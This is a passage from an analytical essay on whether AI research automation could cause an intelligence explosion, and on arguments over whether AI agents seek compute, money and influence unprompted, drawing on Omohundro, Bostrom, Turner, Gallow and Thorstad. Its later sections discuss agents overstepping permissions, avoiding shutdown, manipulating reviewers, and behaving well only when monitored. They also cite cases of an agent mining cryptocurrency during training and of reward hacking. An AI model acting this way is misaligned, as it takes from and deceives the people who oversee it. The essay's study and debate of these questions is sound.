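The last value comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), who tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace a good deal of it. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

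The estimates differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and laboratories shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do with a good substitute. But the largest models grew so fast that a single experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Laboratories still shifted their spending towards those experiments, which suggests that researchers were not a good substitute for them. How easily researchers can substitute for computing therefore depends on whether new ideas need testing near full scale.

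The data are too limited to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it drops to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but at 0.89, with equal weights, that ceiling is about 325 times the starting output. Compute would therefore keep progress gradual only if the elasticity were well below 1.

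### Slow and costly experiments

The case against a runaway is strong if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, this would rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but they say it is unclear whether experiments do have to grow. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the problem by themselves. They increase what can be done with the compute for experiments and for the main training run by the same proportion, so the number of experiments at the scale of the main run stays the same.

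The more promising reply is that AI could get better at learning from small experiments. A laboratory that can predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. People already do this to some extent, so the outlook would change only if the skill improved. The fast-thinking researchers in the MIRI reply adapt similarly, by running smaller experiments that finish sooner.

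Some evidence suggests that experiments are the constraint. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. One would expect this if there were plenty of agents but too few chips to run experiments. But tokens are also used to write and check code, and the number of experiments doesn't show whether researchers chose better ones. METR found no clear bottleneck when it studied Anthropic.

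A more convincing sign would be a laboratory that ran many more agents with the same compute for experiments and made discoveries no faster. Compute prices are a weaker sign. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects them to rise if algorithms improve rapidly relative to the supply of chips, but a surge in customers would raise them too. Fast progress also proves little when spending is rising. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities.

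### Goals that are hard to score

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid gains on tasks a program can grade don't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He also points out that a laboratory's agents are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. A loop that amplifies improvement needs variety. He compares the result to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

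The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research can be checked in much the same way as mathematics. He writes that in every field where AI could practise thousands of times against checkable answers, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He is right that much of AI research produces numbers, such as a model's error rate or a program's running time, but someone still has to decide whether a better number means a better model or only reward hacking.

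The difficulty of scoring some goals matters even more for skills outside AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how the industry has narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research, assuming that general superintelligence will follow soon after. If hard-to-score goals are a real limit, results on automatically marked tests should keep climbing while expert ratings of open-ended work stay flat. METR ran an early check of this kind by having models design evaluations. Newer models came closer to a useful design but did not reach one.

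### Research judgement

The most direct test of judgement so far used research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers from Princeton and other institutions gave two of the questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and credits for renting chips. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

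The agents read the literature, set up their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and at recognising when an approach had failed. One revised its paper ten times without satisfying its own automated reviewer, which was more lenient than the human ones. Neither agent spent even half its budget, so a larger one would probably not have helped. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question.

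Other evidence is more favourable to the agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a test in which a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, but that task has a known answer. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, which Claude Mythos Preview usually won, comes closer to testing judgement, although the company drew it from sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, which favours the model. Choosing a good next step at a decision point someone else has identified is also easier than noticing unprompted that four days of work have led nowhere. In the Los Angeles Times, Thickstun summarises attempts to have models improve AI systems as bringing minor gains and no big creative leaps.

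Naam finds the same weakness in the laboratories' own data. Without help, OpenAI's models finished 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a project of 20 such steps, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed only about 5% of the time. Real agents can go back and try again, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Naam also found that OpenAI's figures for July 2026 were no better than those for the first seven months of the year as a whole. Later figures weaken that point, since unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

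At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously. If AI led a growing share of the work over several more generations of models but still completed no tasks autonomously, judgement would be the most likely reason.

### Diminishing returns

Easy discoveries run out even when researchers have excellent judgement. Bloom and co-authors calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The same history can also support the opposite view, because chips kept improving as the industry added researchers, and AI could add them much faster. Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Fort and co-authors studied more than four decades of company data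 and found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research.

Eth and Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, in line with the estimates of r above 1. But Naam estimates that the feedback loop has only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself, while the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply roughly three-fifths. The two calculations use different inputs, and Naam describes his own as tentative. Both imply that the loop is too weak today, but a gap of less than twofold could close within a few model generations, while a tenfold gap might need the breakthrough Naam has in mind.

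Part of the disagreement is about how much adding agents speeds up research. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research workforce, with the software unchanged, makes software improve about 2.6 times faster. Ten doublings, about a thousand times as many researchers, would make it improve about 14,000 times faster. If the speed grew only with the square root of the workforce, it would improve about 32 times faster. Naam reviews experiments with teams of agents and finds even weaker returns on hard problems. At best, each doubling of the number of agents adds a fixed amount, and sometimes the gains stop.

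His evidence may not apply to all of AI research, because a team that can't solve a harder problem may still solve many separate problems faster. He also has to account for OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. He answers that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. OpenAI could find out by repeating the attempt with 100 agents and with 1,000.

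The clearest sign of diminishing returns would be a steady rate of progress while AI did more and more of the research. Naam reports that Anthropic believes more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. This fits the prediction that progress will not accelerate because harder problems will absorb all the added help. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, take a position in between. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress requires more resources.

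### Adoption outside the laboratory

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument about adoption. As Genewein and colleagues summarise it, AI could have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruption. The argument is mainly about how fast society changes. It could be correct even if research in AI laboratories sped up a great deal, because hospitals and factories would still take years to reorganise.

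In 2017 Chollet made the stronger claim that software is only one part of a larger economy, which sets a hard limit on how useful it can become. Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that an AI could design its own molecular machinery and so stop depending on most of the economy. That assumes an ability which, on Chollet's view, software alone would never reach. A simpler reply is that the software loop doesn't require anyone outside the laboratory to adopt the AI. But slow adoption would still limit the revenue that pays for chips and the experience models can gain from real use.

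Slow adoption so far is also weak evidence about the future. Noahpinion cites economic studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, which suggest that a technology often has little effect until it is useful enough to adopt, and that its effects then arrive quickly. If adoption does limit AI progress, AI's skill at a task such as running a factory should improve in step with the number of factories that use AI, no matter how many automated researchers work on that skill.

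Even if the most advanced models stopped improving, AI work could keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

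## The view that agents will seek money, compute and influence without being told

On one long-standing view, capable agents will gather money, compute and influence even if nobody tells them to. People who hold this view assume only that an agent has a goal and is good at finding ways to reach it, not that it desires wealth or power.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His argument doesn't assume that the systems have feelings. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible.

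A robot whose only goal is to win chess games needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so more of either should help it win more games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes that the robot will adopt both as subgoals, and that these could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. Because its goal counts only chess games, nothing in that goal weighs against these crimes.

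The argument isn't specific to chess, because most goals take physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow a better result. Getting them early also helps, because the agent can use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Omohundro expects such systems to look for better ways of using the resources they already have, as well as to acquire more. He lists both trade and theft as ways to acquire them, so the argument doesn't imply that an agent will prefer crime. Its method would depend on the drawbacks of each option and on what else its goal includes.

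Omohundro puts self-improvement first in his order of drives. He explained why in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A system that makes its algorithms more efficient or its learning faster does that work once, and then performs better at everything it does for as long as it runs.

Gaining resources and improving itself can both help an agent do more. A robot with ten computers can analyse twice as many chess positions by getting ten more computers or by rewriting its program to analyse each position in half the time. If it does both, it can analyse four times as many. Each also makes the other more valuable, since a better program gets more out of every additional machine. An agent with a reason to pursue one therefore usually has a reason to pursue the other.

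Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. He was more hopeful about changing their goals. He proposed making those goals cooperative, and creating laws and enforcement for machines like those that restrain people. If the robot's goal also counted harm to other people, robbing a bank would score badly even if the money paid for excellent tutors.

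The argument depends on the system pursuing its goal consistently, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending time and fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a system that examined its own design would find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that every system would have reason to do this. An agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

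### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help achieve many different final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both theses are true, people can predict something about an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

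He named five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims, even though they have no drive to do it.

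Even an agent with a small goal can have a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it could use extra resources to keep checking. If checking had no downside, the agent would never have a reason to stop.

A small penalty for each check changes this. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. If success is worth 1, the first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth about 0.0006. With a penalty of 0.001 per check, the agent checks three times and stops. Limited goals are therefore much safer if designers make sure that the agent's goal always includes a penalty for acquiring resources.

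Bostrom mainly considers a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology that makes resources very easy to acquire. He allows that an agent without such technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, and that competition with similarly powerful agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. He also allows that an agent may have little need to improve its own intelligence if it can get reliable expert advice.

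Today's coding agents are far from Bostrom's main case. People and companies already own the servers and the money, and an agent that needs more of either can often ask for it. The agent still has reasons to acquire resources, but doing so also has drawbacks, and the thesis alone doesn't determine whether the reasons outweigh them.

### When extra compute is worth taking

A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of making a program fast enough on the machine it was given. A second server would raise the chance to 80%, a gain of 0.2 if success is worth 1. Setting up the server costs the agent 0.05 in time and effort. It may also expect a penalty, P, which is the chance that someone objects multiplied by how much the objection would cost it. An agent that simply maximises expected value takes the server if

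0.2 − 0.05 − P > 0

which means that P has to be below 0.15. If an objection would cost the agent 1 and the chance of one is 10%, P is 0.1 and the agent takes the server. If the chance is 20%, P is 0.2 and it doesn't.

The word "forbidden" appears nowhere in this sum. For an order to affect the decision directly, the agent has to attach some weight to obeying it. If W is that weight, the condition becomes

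0.15 − P − W > 0

The table applies this to three of the levels of instruction, with invented values for P and W.

| Instruction | P | W | Net gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2: the agent may use the server | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Takes it |
| Level 3: the instructions don't mention it | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | Takes it |
| Level 4: forbidden, and the agent gives the order no weight | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | Takes it |
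| Level 4: forbidden, and the agent gives the order a weight of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.10 | Leaves it |

If the agent gives the order no weight, its net gain is the same at level 3 as at level 4. A ban might still raise P, because people are more likely to punish an agent that breaks an explicit rule. But then the agent is responding to the enforcement, and would take the server wherever it expected nobody to notice.

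An agent that gives the order weight can still disobey it if the gain is large enough. With the values in the last row, the agent refuses a server that adds 0.2 to its chance of success but would take one that added 0.4. A developer who wants a ban to hold whatever the stakes would have to train the agent to exclude forbidden options from the comparison.

An agent may also have reason not to take resources that nobody has forbidden. If it already had a 97% chance of success, a second server could raise that chance by at most 3 percentage points, too little to justify the effort of setting it up. The agent would leave the server alone even if it had permission to use it. Omohundro and Bostrom are right that extra resources would help with almost any goal, but on many ordinary tasks they would help too little to be worth the trouble.

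### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the structure of a situation can give rise to power-seeking without human-like instincts. Their argument addresses sceptics who have suggested that fears of power-seeking machines come from imagining that AI systems resemble people.

They used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states the world can be in, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A reward function gives each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other.

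In a simple example, an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a choice of three. The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. If the left outcome is shutdown, an optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown three times in four, even if its reward function contains nothing about survival.

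The theorem is more general than this example, but its conclusion is weaker. It applies to any assignment of values to states, whether or not the values are random. Of all the ways to reshuffle those values among the states, the right path is best in at least as many as the left path is.

The proof pairs the single outcome on the left with one of the three on the right and exchanges their values. Every assignment in which left was strictly better then becomes one in which right is strictly better, so left can't be better more often than right. The other two outcomes on the right add to its advantage, but the theorem doesn't determine by how much, and the figure of three in four comes from the example.

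The result holds only under certain conditions. The policy has to be optimal, and the agent has to know which state it is in and maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. The larger set of outcomes has to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and neither set may overlap with any other outcomes the agent could settle into. "Most" also gives every reshuffling the same weight, but developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a well-chosen one could be among the minority for which the left path is best.

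This result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. If the agent at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare one state on the left with one on the right, and with values again drawn at random, each direction would be best half of the time. As the agent gives more weight to what comes later, the share of cases in which the direction with more outcomes is best rises toward three quarters. A coding agent that has two hours to repair a program and gets no credit for anything afterwards therefore has much less reason to keep its options open than one with a goal that never ends.

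Turner and colleagues also define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across many possible goals. If each final state's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state has a power of 1/2. With a choice of two such states its power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. An optimal agent does not always tend to go where its power is greatest. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first action gives more power, but the second is best for two goals out of three because it avoids a detour. Similarly, renting a server gives an agent more options but only delays a job that a laptop could finish.

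"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents concerned with the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The paper states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Critics can therefore object that the theorem describes no agent anyone has built. The paper most clearly succeeds in answering the charge of anthropomorphism, by showing that a tendency to avoid shutdown and keep options open can follow from the way outcomes are arranged, with no human motive in the model.

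### How training could produce the same behaviour

A coding agent might come to seek resources without making a calculation like the one about the server. Reinforcement learning strengthens even the steps that contributed only a little to a good score. Training tasks may include repairing a website, sorting records or speeding up a program, and on many of them an agent does better if it first gets more access, for example by opening more files, installing a tool or starting more processes.

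Suppose an agent initially gets extra access in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 60% when it doesn't. A simple form of training keeps the successful attempts and teaches the agent to imitate them. Out of 100 attempts, 8 successes include extra access and 54 don't, so after one round of training the share of attempts with extra access rises from 10% to about 13%. If the success rates stay the same, that share reaches 66% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

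Nobody in this example told the agent to acquire anything, and the agent has no theory about resources, because the comparing happened in training. The habit may carry over to jobs where nobody wants it, since one network handles all the tasks. It may also stay narrow, and arithmetic can't determine which will happen. A model could, for example, learn to open more files when it repairs code and learn nothing about servers or money.

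Developers can use the same mechanism to discourage the habit. Suppose they count an attempt as a failure whenever they catch the agent taking access it shouldn't have. If they catch it half of the time, its success rate with extra access falls from 80% to 40%, below the 60% it achieves without that access, and the habit dies out. If they catch it less than a quarter of the time, taking access still raises its success rate and the habit keeps growing. Under patchy monitoring, an agent that can recognise when someone is checking may also learn to behave well only then.

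An agent that seeks resources through deliberate planning should behave differently from one that does so out of trained habit. A planner would have no reason to seek administrator rights to correct a spelling mistake, so an agent that did would probably be acting from habit. But a planner might find a source of compute unlike any that training had rewarded. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links instrumental convergence to an agent called ROME, which tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being told to, but that description alone would fit either explanation.

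A learned habit of seeking resources can also combine with planning. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Ngo and others on systems that learn objectives in training that their designers didn't intend. Such objectives matter more once the system can plan. An agent that had learned to value access for its own sake and could plan might look for it in places where habit alone would never have led. Telling the agent that a task didn't need more resources would then have little effect, because the resources would no longer be only a means of completing the task.

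The training explanation fits existing coding agents better than Turner's theorem does, since it requires neither optimal behaviour nor an unlimited future. But its prediction is weaker, because whether an agent forms a habit of acquiring resources depends on which tasks the developers chose and how they scored them. Two equally capable agents could therefore differ greatly in how readily they take resources they weren't given.

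### What compute, money and influence would do for a coding agent

Compute helps most directly, because with more of it an agent can think for longer, run larger tests and make several attempts at once. If it solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. The agent benefits only if it can tell which attempt succeeded, so compute is most useful where a program can check the answer. The benefit also levels off, as another ten attempts would raise the figure only to 99.9%. An agent with one small task therefore has little reason to keep collecting servers.

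An agent with an open-ended task, such as making a program as fast as possible, can always use more compute to run another experiment. It could also use extra machines to hold copies of itself. Omohundro expected advanced systems to spread such copies across different locations so that losing one would matter less. For an agent whose goal extends far into the future, the benefit of extra copies levels off more slowly than the benefit of extra experiments, because the risk of losing machines never entirely goes away.

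An agent can use money to buy server time, data, a software tool, or the work of a person who can do something the agent can't. Because the agent can decide later what to buy, money is useful even when it doesn't yet know what it will need. Turner and colleagues use the saying "money is power" to illustrate their definition of power. How much reason an agent has to accumulate money also depends on the length of the job people give it, apart from how capable it is. An agent that runs a business for a year could use savings, while one whose work ends this afternoon gains nothing from money it can't spend by then.

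Influence here means the ability to affect what people and other systems decide. A coding agent could use it to get a reviewer to approve its changes, to obtain a password or a bigger budget, or to persuade someone not to stop a long run. People control nearly everything else an agent might need, so influence would be useful to it even if it didn't care about status or friends. Bostrom observes that people gather wealth partly for those reasons, and he warns against expecting such motives in a machine. On Omohundro's account, an agent could get people's help through honest trade or manipulation, whichever served its goal better. It is less clear whether influence gained this way would leave people with less control. Turner and colleagues note that there is no formal understanding yet of when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

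Influence is also the hardest of the three to recognise as resource-seeking. An agent that explains why a program needs more memory and asks for another server is doing its job well. If the user agrees, the server becomes a level 2 acquisition instead of a level 3 one. An agent that exaggerated the need would get the same permission, and the purchase would be recorded as approved.

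## The view that resource-seeking needs an instruction or a fault in training

Most people who doubt that agents will seek resources unprompted accept that resources would be useful to agents, but doubt that usefulness alone will lead agents to acquire them. On their view, when an agent takes a server it wasn't given, either someone told it to gain resources or its developers made a mistake in training or confining it.

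### No drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun gave a simple version of this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but doesn't supply the goal. People associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because humans descend from primates among whom intelligence was key to social rank. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct. Even among animals, intelligence and dominance don't always go together. Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet the females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

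This argument works well against science fiction, but it doesn't address Omohundro's chess robot, which has no wish to dominate anyone and breaks into computers because they help it win at chess. LeCun has also compared future AI systems to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often smarter than their leader and mostly don't want the leader's job. He expects engineers to design AI that way. His optimism therefore depends on what goals engineers manage to build in and whether those goals would give an agent reasons to seek resources.

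### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) distinguishes the claim that resources would be valuable for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, which he argues Bostrom conflated. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

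Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with so few drawbacks that it would always do so. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks are small without knowing what the agent wants. This answer works well for an agent we know nothing about, but it is less reassuring about a coding agent, which can rent a server in seconds and may not care whether it has permission.

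The argument also needs an account of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) considers probability-based and fit-based accounts and finds that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

Even an agent that pursues resources may want only a few. David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, therefore adds a third claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the argument for existential risk needs this claim and that nobody has adequately supported it. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things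 that they would accept the loss of human control to gain power.

An agent can cause trouble by seeking far fewer resources than a takeover would require. For example, it might move its work to a colleague's idle server without permission, and Thorstad's argument doesn't rule that out. He admits that he might occasionally bend his own scruples. His argument gives much stronger reason to doubt a takeover than to doubt the everyday resource-seeking that a company using coding agents might encounter.

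### What random goals would favour

To find out how much we can predict from instrumental reasoning alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody has designed. He assigns a random value to every way the world might turn out, drawing each value independently of the others. The average is the same for every outcome, and a value is as likely to fall above it as equally far below it. Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected value.

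If Sia has only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one is to take a second server and the other is to leave it alone. With three or more options, small biases appear. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of two outcomes, decided by a coin toss. If all the values come from the same bell curve, the certain action is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging two random values tends to give a middling result, which is less likely to be the highest or the lowest, so the certain action is also the most likely to be the worst.

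Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later, much as the agent at the fork in Turner's theorem usually takes the path with more outcomes. But this isn't a bias towards safety or wealth. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. The bias favours roulette because it allows more choices later.

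Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He finds a bias towards only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires unchanged, and it holds in many decisions but not all. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

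The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that wants a fast program should value "fast program, one server" and "fast program, two servers" almost equally. If similar outcomes have similar values, a second server is again an advantage, because it makes every outcome with a fast program more likely. When critics of an earlier draft objected to his distribution of desires, Gallow asked which distribution they would use instead.

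Training is likely to give a coding agent goals that favour finishing its task, which makes resources useful to it. Those goals may also include staying within its permissions. Whether the agent uses a server nobody offered it then depends on its training, as the sceptics argue.

### Turner's theorem and trained networks

Turner and colleagues seemed to get a stronger result by counting the ways to reshuffle an agent's values. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reshufflings of a decent person's values would favour one of the three bad options, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one. The count would matter only if training shaped an agent's values so little that it could easily have ended up with any of the reshuffled ones.

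He also argues that the same counting can support the opposite conclusion. In the earlier example of a fork, shutdown was one of four outcomes, and an optimal agent avoided it three times in four. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with nine harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. These states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, make up nine of the twelve outcomes, so by the same reasoning the agent chooses one of them three times in four. If this would work, designers have an easy way to remove the danger. But if a sophisticated agent would regard the nine states as much the same as being switched off, then counting outcomes was never a good guide to its behaviour.

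The objection works better against the claim about shutdown than against the claim about resources. Having nine ways to count sheep doesn't let an agent achieve more than having one, but a second server changes how much it can get done, no matter how we label the outcomes.

Turner himself later warned against applying the result to real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his explanation of it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward. The theorem treats the reward function as a goal that the agent pursues perfectly, whereas in real training reward only adjusts the network. The resulting network does not necessarily pursue reward or maximise anything.

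His follow-up work with Prasad Tadepalli drops the assumption of optimal choice. Suppose the agent at the fork accepts any outcome that is good enough, and only one of the four is. If each outcome is equally likely to be that one, the agent still avoids shutdown three times in four. It doesn't have to maximise anything, so long as changing its goal changes which outcome it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that advanced reinforcement learning could produce power-seeking agents in this way. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. So an agent that doesn't maximise anything could still seek resources, but only tests can show whether a trained coding agent does.

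### Unasked acquisition as a repairable defect

If intelligence alone doesn't make an agent seek resources, an agent that takes them without being asked must have learned to, and engineers can look for the cause. They have found many such causes in simple systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes how an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned in training to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The first agent's reward was badly chosen, and the second had learned a goal that worked only in its training environment.

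Besides penalising unauthorised use in training, developers could run the agent on the idle server in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, or require a credential for the server that the agent doesn't have. Sandboxing and credentials can work without changing the agent's goals, but they fail if the agent gets around them.

Thorstad argues that a threat counts as an existential risk only if it is "durable", meaning that people can't easily fix it. He accepts that some faults will escape detection, but expects more capable systems with broader training to have fewer of them. To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario that the computer scientist Stuart Russell invented.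 The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This shows that the model could recognise the crime when someone described it. An agent partway through a long job has to notice without help that its next step would be unacceptable, and then accept a lower chance of success. Evidence from Chan and colleagues that current systems sometimes cheat suggests that a system can understand a rule and still break it.

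The main reply to the view that resource-seeking is a training defect is that such faults will recur and do more damage as agents become more capable. A reward that penalises using other people's servers may not penalise pressuring a colleague to approve a larger budget. Each repair addresses a way of gaining resources that somebody has already noticed, but a more capable agent can find more ways. It also does more jobs and holds more valuable credentials, so its faults can do more damage.

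Suppose agents do a million jobs a year and, in one job out of 10,000, acquire resources they weren't asked to acquire. That makes 100 cases a year. If fixes halve the rate but the number of jobs quadruples, there will be 200 cases a year. If each case also does twice as much damage, total damage will quadruple even though the engineering has improved.

Correcting faults in training could still be enough to prevent resource-seeking. Commercial flights have multiplied over the decades while fatal accidents have become much rarer, largely because investigators traced each crash to causes that manufacturers and airlines could correct. But a faulty aircraft doesn't look for a way around the repair. The comparison would hold for an agent that stopped when its route was blocked, but not for one that found another route its training had never rewarded.

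### When people give the instruction

Zador and LeCun expect people to turn AI into weapons, but write in Scientific American that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command, and we will have only ourselves to blame". If so, the dispute over whether agents would seek resources without being told to may matter less than it seems, because people will tell them to.

People began telling AI models to seek money or power as soon as the models were capable enough. In March 2023 the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as possible without doing anything illegal, while he carried out its plans. A month later an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, an agent built with the open-source program Auto-GPT, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It searched the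 web for information about weapons and posted on Twitter. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

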